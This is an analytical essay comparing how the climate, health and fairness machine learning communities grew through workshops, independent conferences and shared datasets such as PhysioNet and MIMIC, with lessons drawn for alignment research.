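# What machine learning communities for climate, health and fairness show about growing a research field

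## What are these communities, and what would count as success?

Machine learning is the branch of computer science in which programs learn patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its researchers usually group themselves by technique, such as reinforcement learning, generative models or optimisation. Since the mid-2010s, several groups have instead formed around a public problem. The three clearest examples are the communities working on climate change, health care and the fairness of automated decisions. All three of these issue-driven communities have done field-building, which means deliberate work to enlarge a research field through events, training, grants and shared resources.

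The record of these three communities matters to alignment, a younger field within AI safety that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. Alignment's funders and organisers are now choosing among the kinds of institution that the three communities tried some years earlier. For instance, they have to decide whether to stay inside the big conferences or start their own. Whether the earlier choices worked depends a good deal on how one defines success, and on some peculiarities of how machine learning researchers publish.

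### How machine learning research gets published

Machine learning researchers usually publish at conferences rather than in journals, unlike researchers in most sciences. The mainstream venues, where authors compete for places, are NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems), ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning), ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations) and, for language processing, ACL (the meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics). Journals take papers all year round, but the conferences have a larger audience. NeurIPS (2026) has given 88 journal papers a slot at its December meeting so that more people see them.

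The core of a conference is its main track, whose peer-reviewed papers enter the official proceedings. Authors submit by a fixed deadline. About three reviewers, themselves researchers, then read each paper in full and score it, and a more senior "area chair" weighs the scores (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026, *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*). Roughly a quarter of papers get in. NeurIPS's main track accepted 5,290 of 21,575 submissions in 2025, according to its *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). ICLR (2026) accepted 5,355 of 19,525, a total that includes about 5,000 that authors withdrew. An accepted paper is archival, meaning that it is final and citable and its authors cannot submit it elsewhere.

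Much depends on that acceptance. ICLR's programme chairs, explaining their rules for 2027, describe peer review first as a filter, because nobody can read everything the field produces. They add that institutions also use publication to allocate jobs, tenure, grant money and computing power, because the true impact of research often takes years to show. In *Throwback Thursday*, Raffel adds graduate admissions and department rankings to the list, and worries that such a noisy signal has so much influence.

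NeurIPS has found that its peer review is very noisy. In 2014 and again in 2021, the conference gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Both times, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount, the second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted. In *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning*, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, describes how researchers have adapted by sending a rejected paper straight to the next conference to get new reviewers. He also describes students who ask, two months before a deadline, for an idea that fits into two months. A project that needs a year of negotiation with a hospital to get its data does not fit that schedule well.

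NeurIPS received 9,122 submissions in 2021 and 30,709 in 2026, by Arbuzov and colleagues' count. Growth like this has led ICLR to introduce a limit for 2027 that particularly affects outsiders. An author may appear on only one paper that has no qualified reviewer among its authors, and to qualify, someone must already have published at a major machine learning venue. The programme chairs concede that this may constrain established interdisciplinary researchers who publish elsewhere. A hydrologist or a physician with a strong record in their own discipline fits that description. The overall effect is probably modest. In a simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, the rule blocked 3.6% of submissions, although first-time entrants led about three quarters of those.

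Issue-driven communities have tended to start in the workshops that run alongside a conference's main track. A NeurIPS workshop is a one-day event of seven to nine hours. *Guidance for NeurIPS Workshop Proposals 2026* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an informal place to discuss unfinished work and bring people with common interests together as a community. NeurIPS workshop papers are never archival, so an author can show a paper to a friendly audience and still send it to a main track later. However, a workshop paper counts for much less in a job application.

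A workshop's future is also insecure. Organisers have to submit a new proposal each year, and according to the guidance, a run of successful past editions "neither helps nor hinders". NeurIPS accepted 102 of 454 valid proposals in 2026 (NeurIPS, 2026). The conference supplies a room and a few free registrations, but *NeurIPS 2026 Call for Workshops* (Zamzmi, Ricci and colleagues, 2026) states that it gives organisers and speakers no travel money.

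### The three communities

The climate community wants to use machine learning to cut greenhouse gas emissions and help societies adapt to unavoidable warming. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (Rolnick, Donti and colleagues, 2019), its founding text, is a long survey that covers thirteen areas from electricity to finance. For example, electric grid operators must match supply to demand at every moment, so they keep coal and gas plants running on standby in case clouds cover the solar panels. Better forecasts of sunshine and demand let them keep fewer plants on standby, which lowers emissions. The main organisation is Climate Change AI, a non-profit founded in 2019 by volunteers from universities and companies. It also involves investors, policymakers and campaigning groups. In *Join the CCAI Core Team!*, it asks leading members for five to ten unpaid hours a week. Its workshop,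 which has the same title as the survey, is on the NeurIPS programme for December 2026.

Researchers in machine learning for health work with medical images, patient records and biological data, on tasks such as predicting a patient's risk of cancer or detecting when an image-reading system has failed. Their main organisation is the not-for-profit Association for Health Learning and Inference (AHLI). It runs the Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning (CHIL), which Healey, Fries and colleagues (2026), in *Conference on Health, Inference, and Learning (CHIL) 2026*, describe as a meeting place for clinicians and researchers from both industry and academia. AHLI has also hosted the Machine Learning for Health (ML4H) symposium. CHIL is tiny compared with mainstream venues. In 2023 it accepted 33 of 92 papers, as Mortazavi, Sarker and colleagues (2023) report in *Conference on Health, Inference,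 and Learning (CHIL) 2023*. Authors had to state whether they would share their data and code and whether an ethics board had approved the research, questions that come up constantly when the data describe patients.

The fairness community studies what happens when software makes or shapes decisions about people, in areas such as credit, insurance, parole and immigration. Its central institution is the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (ACM FAccT), which is part of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. The conference seeks out lawyers, social scientists and humanities scholars as well as computer scientists, but it is less clear how far it has managed to mix them. In *Four Years of FAccT*, Laufer, Jain and colleagues (2022) reviewed the conference's papers from 2018 to 2021, 186 of them full-length, and found an outsized focus on machine learning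 and on quantitative work about fairness, at the expense of policy and governance.

### Using machine learning, or studying what it does

Climate change and disease would exist without machine learning, so for the climate and health communities it is a tool. The usual test of a tool is whether it works better than the one already in use. Rolnick and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning may not, and they recommend working with specialists partly because this reduces the chance of using a powerful method where a simple one would do.

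The fairness community studies the machine learning system itself. For example, a program that a court uses to predict which defendants will reoffend may be accurate on average and still make many more mistakes about one racial group than about another. Researchers then have to decide what a fair program would do, such as treat similar individuals alike or have matching error rates across groups. Some of these criteria cannot hold at the same time, and researchers can prove this mathematically but still have to choose which criterion to give up on other grounds. FAccT's remit even includes whether to hand a decision to a computer at all, which nobody can answer by improving a test score.

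The two kinds of work overlap somewhat. The health community has its own researchers on bias, and CHIL's organisers count fairness among the specialisms they need. The distinction is still useful, and alignment falls on the same side of it as fairness, because alignment researchers study how AI systems behave and how that behaviour can go wrong. Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, treat AI safety and fair machine learning as closely related fields for roughly this reason.

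They also found that AI safety and fairness research take different approaches. In their account, AI safety researchers hoped that a system could learn what people want by observing them, so that its designers would not have to decide which values count. Fairness researchers started from standards that courts, banks and other institutions already claim to follow, and tried to translate them into algorithms. AI safety researchers were motivated by fears that future systems would escape human control, and fairness researchers by evidence that existing systems discriminate. This description of AI safety is now dated. The NeurIPS workshops for 2026 include *Interpretability as a Science*, on understanding language models, and *Who Verifies the Agents?*, which both suggest that the field now spends much of its time on existing systems.

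Alignment also differs from all three communities in how much of it machine learning researchers already accept. Kulveit, in *you should go to ml conferences*, argues that parts of alignment and safety are already completely mainstream, and points to safety-relevant papers among the winners of ICML's best paper awards. This is one researcher's reading of one prize list, but if it is even roughly right, machine learning reviewers need less persuading to care about alignment than about power grids. Fairness would then be the best guide to what alignment studies, but would be less useful for predicting how reviewers will receive it.

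### Three measures of success

People who call a research community successful may have quite different things in mind. Three of them are worth keeping apart.

Durable output is research that people keep producing and using after the founding organisers have left and the first grants have run out. Attendance at a launch event is almost no evidence of durability. Durability also differs from growth. CHIL received 92 submissions in both 2020 and 2023, with a peak of 110 and a low of 71 in between, while the mainstream venues were expanding fast.

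Mainstream uptake is a community's share of all the papers that mainstream venues accept. The share matters because the venues have grown so much. If a community has 100 of 5,000 accepted papers one year and 150 of 10,000 a few years later, it has published more, but its share has fallen from 2% to 1.5%.

Outside use means adoption by people or organizations beyond research, such as hospitals, weather forecasters, companies or regulators. A citation does not count, and neither does a press release about a pilot project that nobody continued.

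Two invented communities show how far these kinds of success can diverge. The first works on finding leaks in city water pipes. After ten years, forty water companies run its software every day. Its methods are old and reliable, so reviewers at the mainstream venues see little new in them and accept two papers a year out of 5,000. Then the two founders retire, their grant ends, and nobody maintains the shared data. This community has done very well on outside use, but has had almost no mainstream uptake and left little durable output. The second community works on spotting forged paintings. It places 100 papers a year at the same venues and keeps attracting new research groups long after its founders have moved on. No museum uses its work, because the researchers trained their systems on clean studio photographs and museums need answers about dirty canvases. A funder who cares about water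 and a professor who cares about placing students would reasonably disagree about which community succeeded.

The real communities show the same tension between practical use and publishable novelty. Rolnick and colleagues point to many climate problems for which existing techniques would be enough but still need to be deployed. Solving one of those could bring a lot of outside use but hardly any publishable novelty. In health, published success can come without practical use. At CHIL in 2023, the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou discussed AI tools that, according to published claims, matched board-certified dermatologists, but whose promise had not carried over into practice.

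None of the measures is easy to interpret, either. For uptake, reviewers' shared tastes are a bigger worry than luck in peer review, which should largely cancel out over hundreds of papers. ICLR's chairs say that reviewers judge both whether a paper is correct and whether it is significant, and they call the second judgement "entirely subjective". A low share might therefore mean that a community's papers are weak, that reviewers find its problem dull even when the papers are good, or that authors prefer to publish elsewhere. An archival paper can appear only once, so a paper published at FAccT or CHIL cannot also count towards uptake at NeurIPS, and a community with a thriving conference of its own may look worse on this measure.

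Outside use is the hardest to measure, and much of the evidence is opinion. Laufer and colleagues report that members of the FAccT community generally thought its work had achieved less in the world than they had expected. But only 60 of the 918 people they emailed replied, and those who were disappointed may have been more willing to reply.

Outside use is also harder to identify in alignment research. A grid operator who adopts a forecasting method is plainly outside the research community, but the obvious users of alignment research are the companies that build AI systems, and some of them employ alignment researchers. If a company trains its next model with a method its own staff invented, it is debatable whether that counts as outside use. A stricter test would be whether a company adopts a method developed elsewhere, or whether a regulator requires it.

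## How did each community turn a workshop into a lasting venue?

A workshop with no proceedings and no guarantee of being held again is a weak base for research meant to outlast its founders. The fairness, health and climate communities all ran workshops at machine learning conferences early on, then addressed this weakness differently. Fairness researchers left to start their own conference. Health researchers now have three venues, one of them held alongside NeurIPS. Climate researchers still run a workshop, which meets at NeurIPS for the eighth year in a row in December 2026.

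### Fairness: an early exit

The fairness community's first regular meeting was FAT/ML, a workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning that began around 2014. Other groups ran related workshops on recommender systems, ethics in language processing, and the transparency of data and algorithms. In February 2018, organisers from these workshops held a two-day conference called FAT*. According to the press release on FAccT's website, they expected over 450 attendees, including academics, policymakers and practitioners, for a programme of 17 peer-reviewed papers and six tutorials.

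The organisers of FAT* said they wanted to bring technical researchers together with scholars of law, public policy and the social sciences. Law professors have little reason to attend a workshop at a machine learning conference like NeurIPS, so the organisers held FAT* at New York University's law school. They invited one keynote speaker from a government department and one from a law faculty. They also gave best-paper prizes to a mathematical analysis of how much accuracy a classifier loses by being fair, and to a case study of a child-protection hotline in Pennsylvania whose staff used predicted risk to help screen calls.

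The conference joined the Association for Computing Machinery in 2019 and took its current name, FAccT, right after the 2020 meeting. The 2018 papers appeared in Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a free online series, and the association published the later ones, according to *ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability and Transparency (FAccT)*, an entry in the computer science bibliography dblp. The conference has met every year since its launch, in cities including Seoul and Rio de Janeiro, and held its ninth edition in Montréal in 2026.

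It grew slowly at first. Laufer and colleagues counted 186 full-length papers over the first four years, so the three conferences after the launch averaged about 56 each. The programme chairs' accounts of the last two editions, FAccT (2025) and FAccT (2026), show a much larger event:

| Edition | Full papers submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 725 | about 175 | 24.1% |
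| 2025 | 812 | 218 | 26.8% |
| 2026 | 985 | 325 | 33.0% |

Submissions rose 21% in the last year, compared with about 40% at NeurIPS, but accepted papers rose by almost half. The 2026 chairs attribute this to good submissions and a change in the review process. For the first time, reviewers could send a promising paper back for revision, as journals do, rather than only accept or reject it. They accepted 109 papers outright and sent back 304, with three and a half weeks for revisions. Of those, 216 got in. The extra round probably explains much of the increase, although reviewers would presumably have accepted some of the 216 under the old rules.

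Mixing disciplines, the reason for leaving, has been harder than growing. FAccT now has six focus areas, including one for law and policy and others that suit social scientists and philosophers. Of the 325 papers in 2026, 115 were on evaluation, by far the largest area, followed by 78 on people's experiences and interactions. Law and policy had 30, about 9%, as did the area for normative questions. This fits the imbalance Laufer and colleagues found in the early years. The 2025 chairs, who wanted FAccT to be a "big tent", conceded that some kinds of research were still less well represented.

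FAccT has tried to remove practical obstacles for people from other fields. It accepts Word documents as well as the typesetting format computer scientists use. It also lets authors present a paper without publishing it in the proceedings, because a legal scholar, for example, may need to publish the same work in a law review. Only 11 of the 218 papers accepted in 2025 used that option. Either few of the people who need it are submitting, or they mind publishing in computer science proceedings less than the organisers feared.

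### Health: three venues

Health researchers never moved from workshops to a conference at a single moment. The Machine Learning for Healthcare conference (MLHC) has published proceedings since 2016, the same year as the earliest NeurIPS workshop that ML4H's organisers list among their predecessors. MLHC meets in August, most recently in Baltimore, and its audience includes clinical researchers, ethicists and policy experts. In the call for papers *MLHC '26*, Hughes (2026) asked for archival research papers of 10 to 15 pages. MLHC also accepts shorter, non-archival clinical abstracts, which suit physicians who want to save their results for a medical journal.

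ML4H was a NeurIPS workshop until 2020. In 2021 it became a separate symposium, held in December shortly before NeurIPS. ML4H's *Original Call* (2021) gives the community's growth as the general reason and more time for reviewing as the specific one. The organisers wanted authors to have time to respond to their reviewers, and reviewers to have time to discuss the responses. ML4H gave the same explanation a year later.

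Leaving the conference gave them more time for review. In 2021, authors submitted on 13 September, had until 15 October to write a one-page response to their reviews, and got decisions on 27 October, 44 days after the deadline. A workshop that follows the dates NeurIPS suggests for 2026 has 31 days. The difference of about two weeks is roughly the time an author response and a discussion take.

ML4H already had archival credit, and this was not one of the stated reasons. The organisers had offered a formal proceedings since 2019, and PMLR's *Volume 136* (2020) contains the papers from the last workshop edition. The 2026 rules make every NeurIPS workshop paper non-archival, so under them ML4H would have to choose between its proceedings and its place on the NeurIPS programme.

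The organisers still kept their ties with NeurIPS. They held the symposium at around the same time, and later in the same city. In 2021 they also ran a joint submission system with a NeurIPS workshop on medical imaging datasets, so anyone submitting a short ML4H abstract could tick a box to have both events consider it.

The symposium has grown since. *Machine Learning for Health (ML4H) 2023*, by Hegselmann, Parziale and colleagues (2023), reports 212 submissions, over 40% more than the year before. Of these, 136 were for the archival proceedings, which accepted 39. A non-archival track called Findings, for newer ideas and useful resources, accepted 71. Eleven days before the event, 221 people had registered. The 2024 edition lasted two days instead of one. *Recent Advances, Applications and Open Challenges in Machine Learning for Health*, by Adibi, Cao and colleagues (2025), records its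 13 roundtable discussions, including one on why engineers and clinicians struggle to work together. PMLR's *Volume 297* (2025) lists 74 archival papers from the fifth symposium, held in San Diego in December 2025, almost double the 39 accepted in 2023.

CHIL, the youngest of the three, held its first conference in 2020 and has been part of AHLI since 2022. It has hardly grown, with 39 research papers from the seventh edition in PMLR's *Volume 333* (2026), compared with 33 in 2023. Its programme is distinctive. In 2023, as Mortazavi and colleagues describe, CHIL staged deliberately contentious debates, for instance on whether artificial patient records protect privacy better than adding statistical noise to real ones. It also held short talks about methods that had surprisingly failed. Such sessions are harder to fit into a one-day workshop and less suited to a main track built around accepted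 papers.

The three specialist health venues meet in June, August and December, so a researcher whose paper misses one deadline does not have to wait a year for the next. But three small venues need three sets of organisers, and these partly overlap. Tom Hartvigsen was a general chair of ML4H and ran CHIL's doctoral symposium in 2023, then helped edit the CHIL proceedings in 2026. Mike Hughes, who sent out MLHC's call for 2026, led a track at CHIL in 2023. AHLI, the umbrella association behind ML4H and CHIL, provides some continuity. Tasmie Sarker of AHLI worked on logistics for CHIL and helped to organise ML4H in 2023, and was still on the team that Healey and colleagues list for CHIL in 2026.

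### Climate: still a workshop

The climate community started with a written agenda, a survey that Rolnick and colleagues released in June 2019. The first workshop took place the same month at ICML in Long Beach. Climate Change AI also dates from that month and became a US non-profit two years later, according to *Climate Change AI*, a profile by The Liveability Challenge, a sustainability programme that partners with the organisation.

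The survey gave machine learning researchers with no background in energy or agriculture something specific to work on. A table near the beginning lists the survey's thirteen areas in rows and several kinds of method in columns, and marks which methods are relevant to each area. A computer vision specialist can read down one column, find an area such as farms and forests, where satellite images reveal deforestation, and turn to the chapter on it.

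The paper also labels particular applications. "High Leverage" marks a bottleneck that experts in the relevant field had identified and that the authors thought machine learning suited especially well. "Long-term" marks work that would have most of its effect after 2040. "Uncertain Impact" marks work that might not reduce emissions at all. Self-driving cars have this last label because they could use less fuel per journey but also lead people to travel more. The labels are judgements, but newcomers can use them to learn which problems people outside machine learning want solved, which is hard to find out from machine learning papers.

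The lead authors, David Rolnick and Priya Donti, were a postdoctoral researcher and a doctoral student at the time. Their 20 co-authors included Yoshua Bengio, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Andrew Ng, who had taught machine learning online to a mass audience, and Jennifer Chayes, then at Microsoft Research. A student who worried that climate work would look like a career detour could point to those names. The names presumably helped, but the survey also came out in a year of intense public concern about the climate, and it is hard to say which mattered more.

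Climate Change AI lists twelve workshops at mainstream venues between June 2019 and April 2025, with one at NeurIPS every year and one at ICML or ICLR every year except 2022. The NeurIPS workshops in 2025 and 2026 bring the total to at least fourteen. The organisation has also organised much of what a conference would offer, including monthly seminars, fortnightly online social hours and summer schools. It has held side events at the United Nations climate summits, where it can meet people who would not attend NeurIPS.

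The workshop's format is designed for people at different stages. Climate Change AI's *NeurIPS 2025 Workshop* (2025) describes three tracks:

- Papers of up to four pages cover work in progress as well as published or deployed work. The method does not have to be new to machine learning if the setting is new, and a company may keep proprietary details to itself.
- Proposals of up to three pages set out an idea for future work. Results are optional, but authors have to explain why current methods fall short.
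- Tutorials are executable notebooks that teach a method or tool on a climate problem. Reviewers see each one twice, first when it is about 80% complete.

All authors must explain how their work could help with climate change. The organisers ask them to specify who would use the result and why a better accuracy score would matter to that user. The list of welcome topics has grown to 24, nearly twice the number of areas in the survey, and now includes oceans, biodiversity and indigenous knowledge.

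A mentorship programme pairs less experienced authors with experts for about three weeks before the deadline. Mentors commit at least four hours. They may suggest literature or explain why an application would not work, but organisers do not expect them to write code. A mentor can become a co-author only if the mentee raises it. Four hours of mentoring will not make a weak project strong, but it takes little time and connects climate scientists and machine learning researchers who know little about each other's fields.

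Climate Change AI turned to a journal for archival credit. Cambridge University Press' *Call for Papers* (2024) invited workshop authors to expand their papers for a special collection in *Environmental Data Science*. Two of the guest editors were from Climate Change AI. Authors without funding paid nothing. The call ran from January 2024 to October 2025, so it covered only some of the workshop's editions.

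The workshop's growth is hard to establish. NeurIPS requires organisers of a returning workshop to state its past submissions, acceptances and attendance in their proposal, but Climate Change AI's calls for 2025 and 2026 give none of these figures. Climate Change AI's *NeurIPS 2026 Workshop* (2026) introduces a rule that is an indirect sign that reviewing has become a burden. If any author of a paper has had two or more papers accepted at earlier climate workshops or related venues, the team must nominate a reviewer, who takes on up to three papers. Organisers may reject the submission unread if nobody does the reviews.

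### What each route gains and loses

Archival credit is the most obvious reason to leave. Authors at FAccT, MLHC, CHIL and ML4H can get it directly, while authors at the climate workshop have to go through a second round of writing and review elsewhere. The journal collection made that easier for a while, but a journal article is an odd fit for a field that publishes mainly at conferences.

Many researchers don't want this credit from a specialist venue, though. Of the 110 works that ML4H accepted in 2023, 71 were in the non-archival track. Reviewers had moved 31 of these from the proceedings track, but researchers had chosen the non-archival track for the other 40 from the start. So ML4H still does a lot of what a workshop does, even though it has not been one since 2020.

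The case for controlling one's own reviewing is stronger, although workshop organisers already choose their own reviewers and criteria. The climate workshop, for example, can accept a paper that applies an old method to a new problem, which a main-track reviewer might reject as unoriginal. But workshop organisers cannot choose the calendar. Zamzmi and colleagues set 29 September 2026 as the last day for decisions and allow no extension. FAccT's chairs could experiment because they had nobody else's schedule to fit. They gave authors 48 hours to answer reviews in 2024, six days in 2025 and three days in 2026, when they needed the time for revisions.

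Running an independent venue also takes far more volunteers. NeurIPS allows a workshop at most eight organisers. In 2023, ML4H had 31 organisers, 19 area chairs and 182 reviewers, and CHIL had 30 organisers for 33 accepted papers. Organising a conference is useful experience for a doctoral student, but this is a lot of work for the number of papers. Much of it goes into logistics, sponsorship and publicity, some of which the host conference would otherwise handle.

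Leaving does not solve the shortage of reviewers either. FAccT had almost 700 reviewers in 2025 but only 640 in 2026, when it had 173 more papers. The average reviewer handled 4.4 papers. Some reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, so the programme chairs had to chase them and then find emergency replacements. The chairs recommend a limit of four or five papers per person in future, to be achieved mainly by recruiting earlier. FAccT already required authors to sign up to review, much as the climate workshop now does.

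The main risk of leaving is losing contact with general machine learning researchers. The titles of the 102 workshops that NeurIPS accepted for 2026 give a rough idea of what happened in each case. None contains the word "fairness". At least five are about clinical medicine, so other organisers have taken ML4H's place. The climate workshop is there, along with a separate one on power grids. Titles are crude evidence, because fairness researchers may well be speaking at the workshops on trustworthy AI, and plenty of fairness work could be in the main track. Even so, someone who browses the workshops without a plan is now more likely to come across climate or health than fairness.

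A workshop that stays inside a machine learning conference has the opposite problem, because it is harder to attract people from other fields. The climate workshop's organisers warn authors from those fields that most of the audience will have a machine learning background. A power engineer would have to travel to a machine learning conference for one day, and the workshop normally requires accepted authors to present in person or send a substitute. In 2026, NeurIPS has also split its workshops between Sydney, Paris and Atlanta. The climate workshop is in Sydney, so researchers at the other two sites can only watch a live stream.

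Meeting next door to NeurIPS, as ML4H does, keeps the machine learning audience but seems to attract much the same people as NeurIPS. Among 2023 registrants who answered a question about their main community, 78% gave machine learning or computer science and only 12% gave health or medicine. Hegselmann and colleagues describe this majority as similar to previous years. Holding the conference at a children's hospital's research institute, as CHIL did in 2026, is probably a better way to meet clinicians.

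The remaining risk of staying within a larger conference is that it may reject the workshop. Fewer than a quarter of workshop proposals succeeded in 2026, and organisers of a series have to explain how the new edition will differ from earlier ones. Zamzmi and colleagues list "leaning too heavily on past success" among the common mistakes. Yet the climate workshop was accepted eight years in a row, which would happen only about once in 256 attempts if it had an even chance each year. Reviewers evidently like it, and the organisers' experience counts in its favour even if the name of the series does not. The organisers have also spread the risk by running workshops at ICML and ICLR. Their record doesn't show that a typical workshop is safe, because it leaves out those that NeurIPS dropped after two or three years.

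The yearly selection may even have made the climate workshop more robust. NeurIPS expects every series to bring in new organisers, and Climate Change AI has gone well beyond that requirement. Only Nadia Ahmed is on the organising lists for both 2025 and 2026. Since the workshop can replace almost its whole team in a year, it does not depend much on any one organiser, but it does depend on Climate Change AI to keep the mailing list, tutorials and mentorship programme going between editions. Rolnick, who led the 2019 survey, is back among the organisers for 2026, so it is not yet clear that the workshop can survive without its founders.

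## What did shared datasets and benchmarks contribute?

Researchers need data, and data about patients, defendants or power grids are hard to get. A shared dataset gets around this problem, and a benchmark adds a fixed task and a score so that people can compare their methods. The three communities ended up with very different resources. Health researchers have a large set of hospital records that a paid team maintains. Fairness researchers relied for years on three small tables. Climate researchers have an excellent record of the weather but little shared data on energy, buildings or farming.

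### How a dataset attracts researchers

Suppose that 50 research groups want to predict which intensive-care patients will get worse, and each would need two years to negotiate with a hospital and organise its records. Working separately, they would spend a total of 100 years on this preparation. If one group shares its data, the total falls to two years plus upkeep.

Shared datasets and benchmarks also make results comparable. If one group reports 85% accuracy on patients in Leeds and another reports 80% on patients in Lyon, the first group may have a better method or just easier cases. If both groups test on the same patients and score their results the same way, the difference is more likely to come from the method.

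A shared dataset lets a newcomer write a first paper fairly quickly. A doctoral student can download the data, rerun a published method, change one part of it and report whether the score improves. This can fit into the two months before a conference deadline, and the student needs no contacts at a hospital. Each new paper also makes the dataset more attractive to the next author, because reviewers recognise it and expect a comparison with earlier results.

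A convenient dataset can attract people as effectively as a good one, even if it misrepresents the real problem.

### Health: PhysioNet and MIMIC

In 1975, researchers at MIT and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital began to digitise electrocardiograms, recordings of the heart's electrical activity. They wanted other groups to use the recordings too. They finished 48 half-hour recordings in 1980, having labelled each of about 109,000 heartbeats. Merchant writes in *How a medical database developed at MIT evolved into a global standard* that the team expected fewer than a dozen groups to be interested, but posted about 100 copies on tape over the next decade.

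According to Clifford's *From PhysioNet to foundation models* (2026), they had also sent out about 400 copies on CD-ROM by the end of the 1990s. Clifford compares this collection with one that the American Heart Association made in the same period but never released publicly. The closed collection was influential, but less so than the open one. Clifford has worked with the Boston team for decades and is not neutral, and one pair of datasets is not much evidence. Still, it is unusual to be able to compare two such similar datasets, one open and one closed.

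In 1999, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for a website, PhysioNet, to share these and other recordings, along with free software for analysing them. PhysioNet now has over 250,000 registered users in more than 180 countries. Merchant reports that over 15,000 publications cited it in 2025. PhysioNet's own total is 49,000 citing articles since 2001, so if the two counts are comparable, nearly a third appeared in 2025. According to MIT Jameel Clinic's *PhysioNet at 25*, researchers contributed most of the site's roughly 400 datasets after 2020.

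PhysioNet had existed for about two decades before most of its growth, which came during the AI boom. The data probably attracted some people to health research, but many would have come anyway and used whatever data they found. Citation counts can't be used to separate these two groups, although studies in other sciences of sudden changes in access can come closer.

PhysioNet's best-known dataset, MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), contains records from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) describes a version with 364,627 people who came to its emergency department or intensive care units between 2008 and 2022. The records include laboratory results, prescriptions and diagnoses. To protect patients, the team removes names and other identifiers and shifts all of a patient's dates by the same random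 amount, into the years 2100 to 2200. Two blood tests taken four hours apart stay four hours apart, but users cannot tell the real date.

Under MIMIC's instructions for new users, a researcher who wants access must complete a training course on research with human subjects, apply to PhysioNet for approval as a credentialed user, and sign an agreement on how to handle the data. The application must include a reference from someone who knows the researcher. The researcher can then download the records or analyse them on a cloud service. This takes longer than downloading an open dataset, but much less time than negotiating with a hospital.

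Shared data can help a newcomer build a research career, as it did for Tom Pollard. Around 2009, Pollard was a doctoral student at a London hospital that produced plenty of data but had not prepared them for research. Merchant recounts that Pollard found MIMIC online, built much of a dissertation on it, and then moved to MIT to help make the next version. Pollard is now PhysioNet's technical director. Clifford received one of the early CD-ROMs as a doctoral student and says the doctorate succeeded because of it. HeroX, a platform for prize competitions, attributes Clifford's first research post at MIT to a PhysioNet competition in 2002.

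These success stories come from PhysioNet itself, and we have no matching accounts from students who downloaded the data and gave up. But both researchers later ran parts of the resource they had started on. Clifford has led the competitions since 2015.

The PhysioNet Challenges are annual competitions that last eight or nine months. About 100 teams, averaging four members each, work on a single medical question. In 2026, they are trying to predict cognitive impairment from recordings of sleep, according to PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026).

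PhysioNet's rules make it hard to win by luck. Teams send in their code, and the organisers run it on test data that they never release. A team gets up to five trial entries and ten official ones, then chooses one for the final test. On Kaggle, a popular commercial competition platform, competitors can typically enter five to ten times a day. With thousands of entries, some will score well by chance, and competitors may gradually fit their methods to the quirks of the scoring data. PhysioNet's organisers also check that they can retrain each model from the submitted code. Every team has to write a four-page paper and defend its approach at a conference, so a newcomer who finishes has a publication and has met others working on the problem.

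The 2025 Challenge was also unusually close to a real decision. Teams had to detect Chagas disease, a parasitic infection found mainly in Central and South America, from electrocardiograms. A blood test can confirm the infection, but there are not enough tests for everyone, so the organisers chose a score that reflected how many the regional health system in Brazil could perform. A model that flags half the population may catch nearly every case, but it does not help a clinic that can test only a small fraction of people.

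### What the reliance on MIMIC cost

MIMIC made one hospital's patient records easy to study, and many researchers used no others. Sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, is a popular subject because early treatment saves lives. *Early Prediction of Sepsis in the ICU Using Machine Learning* (Moor, Rieck and colleagues, 2021) found 22 eligible studies, 12 of which used MIMIC. A broader review, *Dynamic Prediction of Patient Outcomes in the Intensive Care Unit*, found that 21 of 36 studies used it.

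A model trained on one hospital's data may learn that hospital's practices as well as the biology of disease. For instance, doctors usually order certain blood tests only once they suspect a problem, so a model can learn that the presence of a test predicts sepsis, and then fail at a hospital that gives the same test to everyone. The standard check is external validation, or testing the model on patients from somewhere else. Only three of the 22 sepsis studies did this, as did only four of the 36 studies in the broader review.

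MIMIC does not deserve all the blame for this. In the study details that Moor and colleagues give, all three sepsis studies with external validation used MIMIC as one of their datasets, and both studies that shared their code also used it. The ten studies without MIMIC reported neither external validation nor shared code. Without a public dataset, these researchers might well have each studied a single private hospital, and nobody else could have checked their results.

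Health still compared badly with other applied areas of machine learning. McDermott, Marinsek and colleagues (2019), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health*, read more than 300 papers from several areas, mostly to see whether other researchers could repeat the work:

| Share of papers that | Health | Computer vision | Language processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| used a public dataset | 51% | over 90% | over 90% |
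| released code | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| used more than one dataset | 19% | 83% | 66% |
| reported how much results varied | 38% | 17% | 33% |

Health did better only on the last measure. Privacy explains much of the gap in public data, but it is a weak reason for withholding code, which need not contain patient records.

Sharing data without code also makes results on a common dataset harder to compare. *Reproducibility in critical care* (2017) examined studies that used MIMIC to predict which patients would die. *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit* summarises the results for 28 studies: when the replicators followed the published descriptions, their patient counts were off by more than 25% in over half of the cases. A paper might say that it includes adults who stayed for at least a day, but not whether a second stay by the same person counts. Two papers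 can then report scores on MIMIC that come from quite different groups of patients.

MIMIC's maintainers responded with a shared code repository that lets researchers reuse the same definitions. According to *Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025), using it reduced the variation in sample size from over 25% to under 5% in replications of mortality studies. The repository took little work compared with collecting the data.

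The wider field has been slower to change. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, searched thousands of health AI papers from 2018 to 2024 for the names of public datasets and links to code. They found that 74% used private data or shared no code. This figure seems about right, although the search misses some public datasets. When they checked 30 papers by hand, half used public data, compared with a third according to the search. But only 23% of the 30 shared code, so at least 77% used private data or shared no code.

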